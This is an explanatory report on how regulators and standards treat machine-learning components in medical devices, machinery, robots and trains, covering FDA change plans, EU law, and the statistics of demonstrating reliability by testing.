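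| Accept images from a different technology, such as CT | Yes |
| Detect collapsed lungs as well, even with the same accuracy | Yes |
| Send the results directly to patients | Yes |
| Relax the permitted loss of sensitivity from three points to five | Generally yes, because this changes the plan itself |

The result in the second row holds even though the change was in the plan and the new reference standard might be better, because the FDA agreed to the change only together with a particular way of testing it. If makers could replace the test afterwards, they could look for one that their model happened to pass.

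If the retrained program fails the agreed test, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the program. However, the maker may test again if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a corrupted file. Repeated tests on the same images are risky because developers gradually learn what those images contain, so the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

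The guidance isn't binding, but a maker who departs from an authorised plan can break the law. The FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek a seizure or an injunction. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) also point out in their law firm summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, that the guidance covers quality-system duties, so a maker can't treat the plan as a one-off document for reviewers.

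A competitor that uses the X-ray program as a predicate must compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan. It can compare against an updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

### Models that update themselves

The FDA is more open to continual learning than the FAA or TR 5469. It will consider change plans in which software updates the model automatically, and even plans in which each hospital's copy develops differently. It suggests that makers set limits on how much automatic updates can change the model, and discuss those limits with reviewers early.

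It hasn't decided what those limits should be. For the X-ray program, a maker might require every update to pass a fixed set of test images before it takes effect, and restore the old version if it fails. But after a year of automatic updates, the model could become good at those particular images, which is the same problem that repeated manual tests create. And if 200 hospitals each have a different local version, good results in one hospital are weak evidence about the others, and a fault may affect too few patients for anyone to notice a pattern.

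### Monitoring and recalls

US law requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as certain malfunctions. For devices with change plans, the FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and effectiveness as updates reach users. It asks how they will link adverse events to particular versions, detect a decline in performance for one group of patients, and return to an earlier version if necessary. Tarver named drift, bias and hallucination as reasons for monitoring.

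Public records suggest that the clinical evidence for authorised devices is often limited. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) analysed the records of 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 (about 43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised controlled trial.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had 182 recalls between them. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 recalls. About 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

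These results are a good reason to ask for more clinical evidence, but they don't show that its absence caused the recalls. Companies may validate some kinds of device more often than others, and those kinds may also differ in risk. A device can also have unpublished evidence that the FDA has seen. A recall also doesn't necessarily mean that the model was wrong, since many AI-enabled devices are large machines with conventional parts that can fail. In the US, a recall can be as simple as a software correction, so the number of recalls doesn't measure harm.

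The lack of a recall doesn't show that the other 890 devices are safe. A radiologist who finds a misplaced tube an hour late may never learn that the program should have flagged it. The FDA recognises this problem and asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event. A manufacturer that looks carefully for such errors may well have more recalls than one that doesn't.

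### The European route

In the EU, the maker of the X-ray program would apply to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa and needs this assessment. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The maker may use clinical data from an equivalent device, but equivalence is not a separate route to market, as it is under 510(k).

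The notified body also has to approve changes that could affect safety or performance. The 2017 regulation has no counterpart to the FDA's change plan, but the EU AI Act, which adds its own requirements for many of these devices, allows for changes that the maker specified at the first assessment.

Change plans may spread to other countries. In August 2026 the IMDRF finalised a document that sets out principles for regulators and lists what a plan should contain, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The document covers only software, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, and each regulator still has to decide whether to adopt it. For now, a maker may be allowed to install an update in the United States while it waits for approval to install the same update in Germany.

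### Devices that generate text

A classifier that outputs "misplaced" or "not misplaced" is fairly easy to score. A generative model that writes a whole radiology report is harder to score because it could make thousands of different mistakes, and two good reports on the same image may have almost no sentences in common. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards.

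The paper proposes assessing risk by both how independently the device acts and how much a wrong output matters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine it. Assessing the two separately distinguishes cases that a single scale would confuse. For example, a program that drafts a report for a radiologist to check is less independent than one that orders a scan itself, even if an error in either could delay the same diagnosis.

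RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the FDA's approach "competency-based". According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, this has led some experts to question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. US states license doctors, so it isn't obvious who should decide whether a machine is competent to do the same job.

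The FDA received more than 500 comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, and their advice differed widely (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients and healthcare providers as well as manufacturers (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). British regulators are also working on the problem and discussed it with their US counterparts at a conference in October (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*). The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027. The draft would still need comments and revision, and the guidance on ordinary AI devices has already been in draft for nearly two years.

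## What does European law require of machines, robots and trains that use machine learning?

From 20 January 2027, European law will require machine makers to control how a learned component can change, keep records of what it does and, in some cases, have an outside body assess it. Nobody has settled whether the outside assessment applies to the most common kind of component, a model that stops learning before the maker sells it. More detailed duties on data, human oversight and accuracy are due by August 2028. European law currently sets no minimum accuracy for a learned component in a machine, robot or train.

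### Requirements, standards and assessors

EU product laws set essential requirements, which describe the result a product must achieve and mostly leave the method open. For example, errors in the logic of a machine's control system must not lead to hazardous situations. Harmonised standards supply the methods, and a maker who follows them gets the presumption of conformity. Makers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most machines, but they need a notified body for some riskier ones, as the maker of the X-ray program does.

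The requirements apply even where no standard exists. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (August 2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reports that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the machinery rules. A maker therefore has to work out what the requirement on logic errors means for a network that is wrong 2% of the time. Read literally, the requirement would rule out the network unless something else made its errors harmless. But if the state of the art doesn't allow a maker to meet an objective fully, the law says the maker must come as close as possible.

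### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), known as the Machinery Regulation, is a 2023 law that replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines, including robots, and safety components sold separately, including software. It excludes trains and most road vehicles, but not machinery mounted on them.

Several of its requirements matter for learned components. For the warehouse robot in TR 5469, whose network estimates distances so that conventional software can stop the motor, they would work like this:

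- The risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the robot's behaviour evolves in the way its maker intended.
- Neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.
- The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.
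- It must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and data on its safety-related decisions for one year. Authorities can request these records to check conformity.
- Where relevant, it must tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

The limit on movement is fairly easy to check, because conventional software can enforce it. The duty to record decisions is vaguer. The maker might store every camera image, only the network's distance estimates, or only the commands to stop. An accident investigator would want the images, but the Regulation doesn't specifically require them.

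The Regulation's rule on learning is slightly more permissive than TR 5469. It prohibits only changes that could be dangerous, whereas TR 5469 does not provide for any learning during operation in or near a safety function. DGUV Test, the testing and certification organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, has a similar principle that continuously learning systems must not dangerously influence safety functions. A robot could therefore keep learning faster routes if a separate, fixed function still stopped it in front of people.

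Retraining after sale can also shift responsibility. A warehouse takes on the maker's duties if it retrains the network in a way the maker didn't foresee, and the added risk requires new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system. The law calls this a "substantial modification". An update the maker planned doesn't count.

### Does a frozen model have "self-evolving behaviour"?

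The Regulation lists six categories that always need a notified body. Two involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The maker can choose whether the notified body examines the design, examines each individual machine, or audits the company's quality system.

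For built-in systems, the notified body assesses only the system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This saves work, but the assessor still needs to know what machine the system will control, because a distance estimate that is accurate enough for a slow robot may be too inaccurate for a fast one.

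The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Most learned components adapt only during training and have fixed parameters when they go on sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the phrase still covers them because their behaviour came from an adaptive process and is hard to predict. Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), a set of slides from an Austrian industry association, takes the opposite view, citing recital 55. Both organisations have a commercial interest, since Intertek sells assessments and the association's members would have to pay for them.

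The wording probably favours the Austrian reading, because a model with fixed parameters doesn't evolve and the rules on risk assessment refer to an "intended evolution" of behaviour during the machine's life. But Intertek's reading fits the Regulation's purpose better. A seriously risky category can need a notified body because harmonised standards are missing or because methods of assessing its risk are uncertain, and both reasons apply to a model with fixed parameters. The Austrian reading would also leave the two categories almost empty, since few makers would let a safety function keep learning. A maker who relied on it would therefore be taking a legal risk.

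The choice of reading matters much more for some products than for others:

| Product with a frozen model | If the phrase covers frozen models | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that detects people, sold separately as a safety component | Notified body | Notified body, unless the maker follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement |
| Hand-fed metal press with its own learned hand detector | Notified body for the detector | Notified body for the press, with the same exception |
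| Warehouse robot with its own learned person detector | Notified body for the detector | The maker assesses everything itself |

The exception in the first two rows exists because devices that detect people and most hand-fed metal presses are on a second list. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), makers of products on this list may assess themselves if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. As long as no such standards cover AI, the maker of a hand detector that uses machine learning will probably need a notified body on either reading. A document published by idw, a German science news service, makes the same general point that more AI systems need outside assessment when standards are missing.

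The warehouse robot isn't on either list, so whether anyone outside the company has to examine its detector depends on which reading applies. The European Commission is preparing non-binding guidance. By 11 November 2026 it had published four chapters, but the editorial group had not fully approved the draft chapter on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Makers may have to choose a reading before that chapter is published.

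### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for the makers of high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. There are now two ways to qualify:

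1. The maker intends the component to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
2. A failure of the component would endanger them.

A network that inspects finished parts for scratches is normally neither, and the omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, convenience or performance. But a maker can't avoid the duties by describing a dangerous component as a convenience. A program that schedules work on a press qualifies under the second test if its failure could injure someone.

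FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists the main duties, including risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. For the X-ray program, they and the duty on data amount roughly to this:

| Duty | What the maker must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, test against limits set beforehand, and repeat this throughout the product's life | The limits |
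| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative images, as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias | How many images, and from how many hospitals |
| Logging | Make the program record events automatically | Most of the content of the records |
| Human oversight | Enable radiologists to understand the program's limits, overrule it and stop it | How to show that they will notice its mistakes |
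| Accuracy and robustness | Achieve an appropriate level, state it in the instructions, and protect the program against faults and attacks | What level is appropriate |

The maker also has to keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and monitor the product after sale. Much of this resembles what the FDA recommends, but EU law will require it. A maker that has good evidence for American reviewers could reuse much of that evidence, but would still have to decide whether 90% sensitivity is "appropriate".

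### When the duties apply, and to which products

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original duties would have started. The official reasons for the delay included late standards and unprepared national authorities.

| Product | How the AI Act's duties reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | Directly | 2 August 2028 (originally 2027) |
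| AI in machines and robots | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, aircraft and trains | The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes certain rules for each sector | The instruction has applied since 27 July 2026, but it sets no general date for the rules |
| Stand-alone high-risk AI, such as recruitment software | Directly | 2 December 2027 (originally 2026) |

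#### Machinery

The omnibus moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. White & Case's law firm summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, describes this change but still lists machinery with medical devices in its section on dates. The same date applies to both, but a robot maker's duties will be in the Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

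The new requirements must reflect the Act's duties on risk, data, logging, oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring and incident reports. EUROGIP expects the change to spare makers a separate assessment under each law, but says this depends on what the Commission writes. Machines sold in the meantime need only meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, which contain much less about training data.

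The dispute over frozen models also affects whether the new requirements apply. They will cover AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification of AI in a product depends on whether the product needs a third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, the warehouse robot doesn't need one. Its person detector would then seem to be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new duties on data and accuracy, although a worker could be badly hurt if it failed. The Commission could avoid this result by interpreting "self-evolving behaviour" broadly or by adding such robots to the list.

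#### Medical devices

The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, so the maker of the X-ray program will have to meet it as well as the Medical Device Regulation. A single conformity assessment will cover both sets of requirements. Notified bodies for medical devices can check the AI requirements if they have already shown that they meet conditions such as independence and technical competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

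The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where a product law can replace the Act's duties because it already provides equal protection. The maker may therefore have less to do than the Act now requires, but it won't know how much less until the Commission decides.

If a maker sells the first copy of a device's program before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This is reasonable for a product that works, but it gives the maker a reason to delay retraining. American makers had a similar reason before the FDA introduced change plans.

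### Standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write standards for the Act. Its main subjects follow the legal duties:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of data sets, with separate work on bias
- logging, transparency and human oversight
- accuracy and robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management

The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025, but a draft gives no presumption of conformity. In July 2026 the EU's legislators still cited the delay in standards as a reason to postpone the duties. After the omnibus took effect, White & Case noted that many of the standards and guidelines were still in development.

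Machine makers may also be able to use these standards. Until the machinery rules have their own harmonised standards on AI, a maker who follows the AI Act's standards will be presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI. But these standards also have to suit products such as recruitment software, so they can hardly specify how many people a warehouse robot may fail to detect. The omnibus therefore requires the Commission to request further standards that help makers comply with the AI Act and the product laws together.

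#### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Some companies already advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. To earn a certificate, a company must show an auditor that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, checks its own work and corrects problems.

The certificate is evidence about the organisation, not any product. If the maker of the warehouse robot has one, its engineers probably record where their images came from and who approved each model. The robot could still fail to see a crouching worker, because the auditor doesn't test the detector and the standard sets no limit on its errors. A buyer should also ask for the robot's own test results.

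An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The standard lets an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act requires a quality system that ensures each high-risk product meets the law. JTC 21 drafted prEN 18286 for that purpose.

### Robots that work near people

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation with tools, guards and other machines. ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025. They include more detailed requirements for safety functions than the 2011 editions, and guidance on robots that share a space with workers.

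Neither part has separate requirements for machine learning. If a learned detector stops the robot when somebody approaches, it has to be as reliable as any other safety function in that role, and its maker faces the same problem as under IEC 61508. If the network only selects which box to pick up, conventional functions can limit the robot's speed, force and reach regardless of the network's output.

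Humanoid robots make this separation harder. An ordinary robot arm usually becomes safe when its power is cut, but a walking robot may fall on somebody. In 2025, ISO began project 25785-1 on industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. Many such robots use learned controllers to stay upright, but the project isn't specific to machine learning.

The European Union's machinery rules already require that a machine be stable enough not to fall over and that its emergency stop create no additional risks. If a humanoid robot needs a learned controller to sit down safely after a stop command, the controller is probably part of a safety function. The robot's maker would need to show that it can sit down safely on a wet floor or while carrying a load. A conventional device may not be able to take over from the controller.

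### Trains

The Machinery Regulation excludes trains and the AI Act applies to them only indirectly, so developers have to look mainly to railway standards. EN 50716, the voluntary European standard for railway software, includes machine learning in its table of design techniques. The table advises against machine learning for software with a safety integrity level (SIL) and makes no recommendation either way for software at the lowest grade, called basic integrity.

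iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft amendment from April 2026 that would add guidance without changing the technical requirements. National committees had until 26 June to respond, and publication is planned for April 2027.

The draft lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving, even with techniques now in development. Three of them also affect the pedestrian detector in a car: incomplete training data, limited test coverage and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The fourth is that the network may have learned the wrong function. For example, if most people in a track camera's training images wear orange vests, the network might learn to detect vests instead of people.

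If a developer uses machine learning for a function with an SIL anyway, it must apply the relevant parts of EN 50716 to the software of the model and the training algorithm. The software that runs the trained model also needs suitable integrity. The draft adds that developers will have to supplement these methods to cover the training process and its result, but it doesn't provide a sufficient set. A railway supplier is therefore in much the same position as the press maker with a Class II network.

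The draft is more permissive about AI as a development tool, for example to turn requirements into test cases. It states that the table's advice doesn't apply directly to such tools, but that developers should record which version of the model they used and consider keeping a local copy in case the supplier withdraws it. Given the same requirements a year later, a cloud service may produce different tests, which would make it hard for an engineer modifying the train's software to reproduce the original ones.

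## How much testing would show that a learned component is safe enough?

To show by testing alone that a component fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a maker needs about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Few makers can do that before they sell a product. Several methods reduce the testing needed, but each depends on an assumption that is hard to check, often that errors are independent. None of the standards and rules described so far sets a maximum error rate for learned components.

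### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the network that stops a metal press fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ times an hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that it works for *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*). The maker wants a test that a network at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3/λ.

After *T* hours without a failure, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this means if the rate were above λ, the chance of seeing no failures in *T* hours would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below λ.

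IEC 61508 has one set of limits for safety functions in frequent or continuous use and another for functions needed no more than once a year. Werling and colleagues reproduce both. The table adds how much failure-free testing would support the upper limit of each SIL with 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure | Failures per demand | Demands without failure |
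|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | About 30,000 |

A single press running day and night would take about 342 years to complete the three million hours for SIL 2. A thousand presses would take four months for SIL 2 and more than three years for SIL 3.

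Functions that are rarely needed are much easier to test, because the maker can simulate the demands in quick succession instead of waiting for them to occur. Butler and Finelli calculated the effect in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from 1993, for a system that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. The expected test time is 1.14 million years if the system handles ten inputs a second, but 1.32 years if it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. A network that continuously processes camera images is much more like the first system.

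The test can also reject products that are safe enough. A network with half the permitted failure rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74%. A test that allows one failure has to last about 4.7/λ hours.

The rule assumes that the test resembles real use. A million hours of testing with bare hands would provide little evidence about dark gloves. The rule also assumes that failures are independent, so a thousand presses under identical factory lights don't count as a thousand separate tests of lighting. Finally, it assumes that the model stays the same. If the maker retrains the network after two million hours, those hours tested the old model, and the maker needs a separate argument that the new one is at least as good.

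### Why accuracy on images is not a failure rate

Suppose the network misses a hand in 5% of camera frames, the miss rate that the stop-sign requirement allowed. The press stops if the network sees the hand in any of ten frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If the misses occur together, perhaps because the network can't recognise one kind of glove, the probability is 5%, even though the accuracy per frame is the same.

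The failure rate also depends on how often a hand enters the press. If that happens once an hour, the network with clustered misses fails 0.05 times an hour, which is 50,000 times the SIL 2 limit. The maker therefore has to count whole events, such as a hand entering the press, instead of frames.

For separate trials, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, use a version of the zero-failure rule:

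*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*),

where *C* is the confidence and *R* is the probability of success in each trial. With both at 0.95, *n* is 58.4, so 59 independent frames without an error are enough to claim 95% accuracy.

A camera that takes 20 frames a second records 59 frames in about three seconds, but those frames aren't independent, just as the aircraft's 12 images of one sign weren't. Even 59 unrelated scenes would support a claim only about scenes of the same kind. If one road scene in 1,000 contains something the network never recognises, there is a 94% chance that none of the 59 will include it.

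### What the classic studies found

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to deaths on American roads, of which there were 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher.

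*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates from RAND and others rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile estimate, which comes from the zero-failure rule. It should also matter little for the 8.8-billion-mile estimate, which assumes 96 deaths.

Fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli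 extended similar curves for six programs to the reliability that the most critical systems need, and estimated that finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

A company's good record on earlier projects is only limited evidence that its next product will be safe enough. If its method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and nothing was known about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones.

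These studies are about ordinary software, but the arithmetic applies equally to learned components. The argument about fixing faults may even be too optimistic for them, since retraining a network to correct one error can create others.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. They reject a common reading of the 1993 paper, that nobody could ever demonstrate a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

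### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Kalra and Paddock's calculation considers only a car's mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapts conservative Bayesian inference for vehicles. This method gives some credit for those precautions. The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, and the method then uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with them.

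Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before the final test, that the press network fails less than 10⁻⁷ times an hour. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that it fails less than 10⁻⁶ times an hour. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance that it is just above 10⁻⁶. After *T* hours without failure, the odds in favour of the claim are

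(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷)*T*).

They reach the necessary odds of 19 to 1 (95%) after about 830,000 hours instead of three million. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 3.3 million hours, and one who started at 95% would need none.

The amount of testing needed therefore depends heavily on the prior belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) rightly suggests that fairly high prior confidence could make testing self-driving vehicles feasible, but the maker has to justify that confidence. Expert judgement, earlier tests and experience with similar products can all help. A sceptical assessor could reasonably start at 50% confidence, in which case the method would not reduce the testing needed.

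The result also depends on how well the maker records failures. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a monitor that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. In one of their examples, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was, and has a minimum plausible rate for each kind, needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed needs about a thousandth as many. The less detailed record makes the product look safer, which is a good reason to require detailed logs.

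In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor who isn't certain that test results are independent becomes more confident at first, but the guaranteed confidence falls towards zero as the failure-free run gets longer. An extremely long run may mean that the monitor is excellent or that conditions stayed easy throughout. To tell these apart, the maker has to vary the conditions, not just test for longer. Salako and Zhao (2022) had earlier studied correlated results in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

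### Testing redundant channels separately

A maker can also build a system from several imperfect parts and test each one. The miss probabilities for the three-sensor car came from an imagined test in which the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate each probability as

(failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2).

A maker who tested the whole system as a single unit would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate of about 1.1 failures in 100,000 encounters. The design therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

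However, this is an average estimate, not a 95% limit. The 95% limits for the three sensors are about 0.30%, 0.47% and 0.63%. At those rates, the system would fail about six times in 100,000. Using all three limits at once is more cautious than 95% confidence requires, but the result shows how much the answer depends on the choice of estimate.

The larger problem is still that the sensors may not fail independently. If a shared failure happens once in 10,000 encounters, there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters won't include one. To show with 95% confidence that shared failures happen less than once in 100,000 encounters, the maker would need about 300,000 encounters with all the sensors running, which would eliminate the saving in testing. Butler and Finelli made this objection to redundant software, arguing that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates.

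Littlewood and Strigini explain that channels built by separate teams can still be expected to share failures because some inputs are harder than others. If one channel fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Werling and colleagues recognise this and give the example of radar and lidar, which can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Different sensors and separate training data make shared failures less likely, but they don't justify multiplying the channels' failure probabilities without further evidence.

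### Simulating the remaining risk

The BMW framework uses simulation to deal with some of these dependencies. For each hazardous scenario, engineers work through roughly the following steps:

1. Find the conditions that affect performance, such as speed or the angle of an obstacle. Track experiments vary several conditions together, because one may matter only in combination with another.
2. Draw a network of causes and effects. Rain, for example, both shortens the distance at which sensors detect objects and lengthens the braking distance.
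3. Estimate the probabilities from fleet data, track tests and accident statistics.
4. Simulate many encounters and calculate how often somebody would be hurt.
5. Find out which conditions contribute most to the risk, change the design and repeat the calculation.

Werling and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a car that meets a vehicle partly blocking its lane in a motorway traffic jam. The car meets this situation once every 50 hours, and 100,000 simulated encounters give an estimated probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. The resulting rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. Human drivers cause such injuries at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour in all situations combined, so the design fails. The engineers then limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

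This is more informative than a count of accident-free miles because it shows why the car is dangerous and what would make it safer. It is also more plausible for a system restricted to traffic jams in dry weather than for one that drives anywhere. But the simulation can include only scenarios and causes that the engineers thought of, and Werling and colleagues accept that no known method guarantees a complete list.

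The simulated injury probability has a 95% confidence interval of about ±20%, but this covers only the randomness of the simulation. A million more runs would narrow the interval but would not account for any cause of injury that the simulation leaves out. The estimate also excludes ordinary software bugs, which the engineers control by following ISO 26262.

Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about simulated testing in 2011. Cheap computers had made very long tests possible, but assessors then had to worry more about whether they could trust the test equipment and the program that checked the answers. If a simulator renders fog inaccurately, for example, even a billion successful tests can be misleading.

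### Where the standards give numbers

Some of the documents do contain numerical limits, but for the whole function or its hardware:

| Document | Numerical limit | What it leaves to the maker of a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Failure rates for complete safety functions | Showing what the component contributes to the rate |
| ISO 26262 | Random hardware failures, for example 10⁻⁸ an hour at ASIL D | The component's error rate |
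| TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 | None | Acceptance criteria and the reasons for them |
| UL 4600 and the UN driving rules | None | Evidence in the vehicle's safety case |
| EASA's guidance | Failure rates for aircraft functions | A performance target and a bound on errors with new data |
| FDA guidance on change plans | None | Pass marks, which the FDA reviews |
| EU Machinery Regulation and AI Act | None | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, under the AI Act |

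IEC 61508 comes closest to requiring statistical evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Werling and colleagues add that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends the same methods at every integrity level, so a more safety-critical component doesn't automatically need stronger statistical evidence.

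### Should a standard fix the number?

The argument for fixed numbers is that risk calculations need them. Littlewood and Strigini think it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers express every other risk in numbers. In 2011 they found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL) showed about a system's reliability. They consider it useful when a calculation shows little reason for confidence.

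Grades can also hide large differences in how demanding the targets are. In the blocked-lane example, the car is allowed to fail only once in two million encounters, yet the tables in ISO 26262 assign this case ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four grades.

Opponents reply that nobody can verify the strictest numbers, so requiring them encourages makers to deceive themselves. Ashmore (2014) takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that measuring software reliability helps show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, but that standards are unlikely to require it because it won't be practical in every case. A company that only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce the risk.

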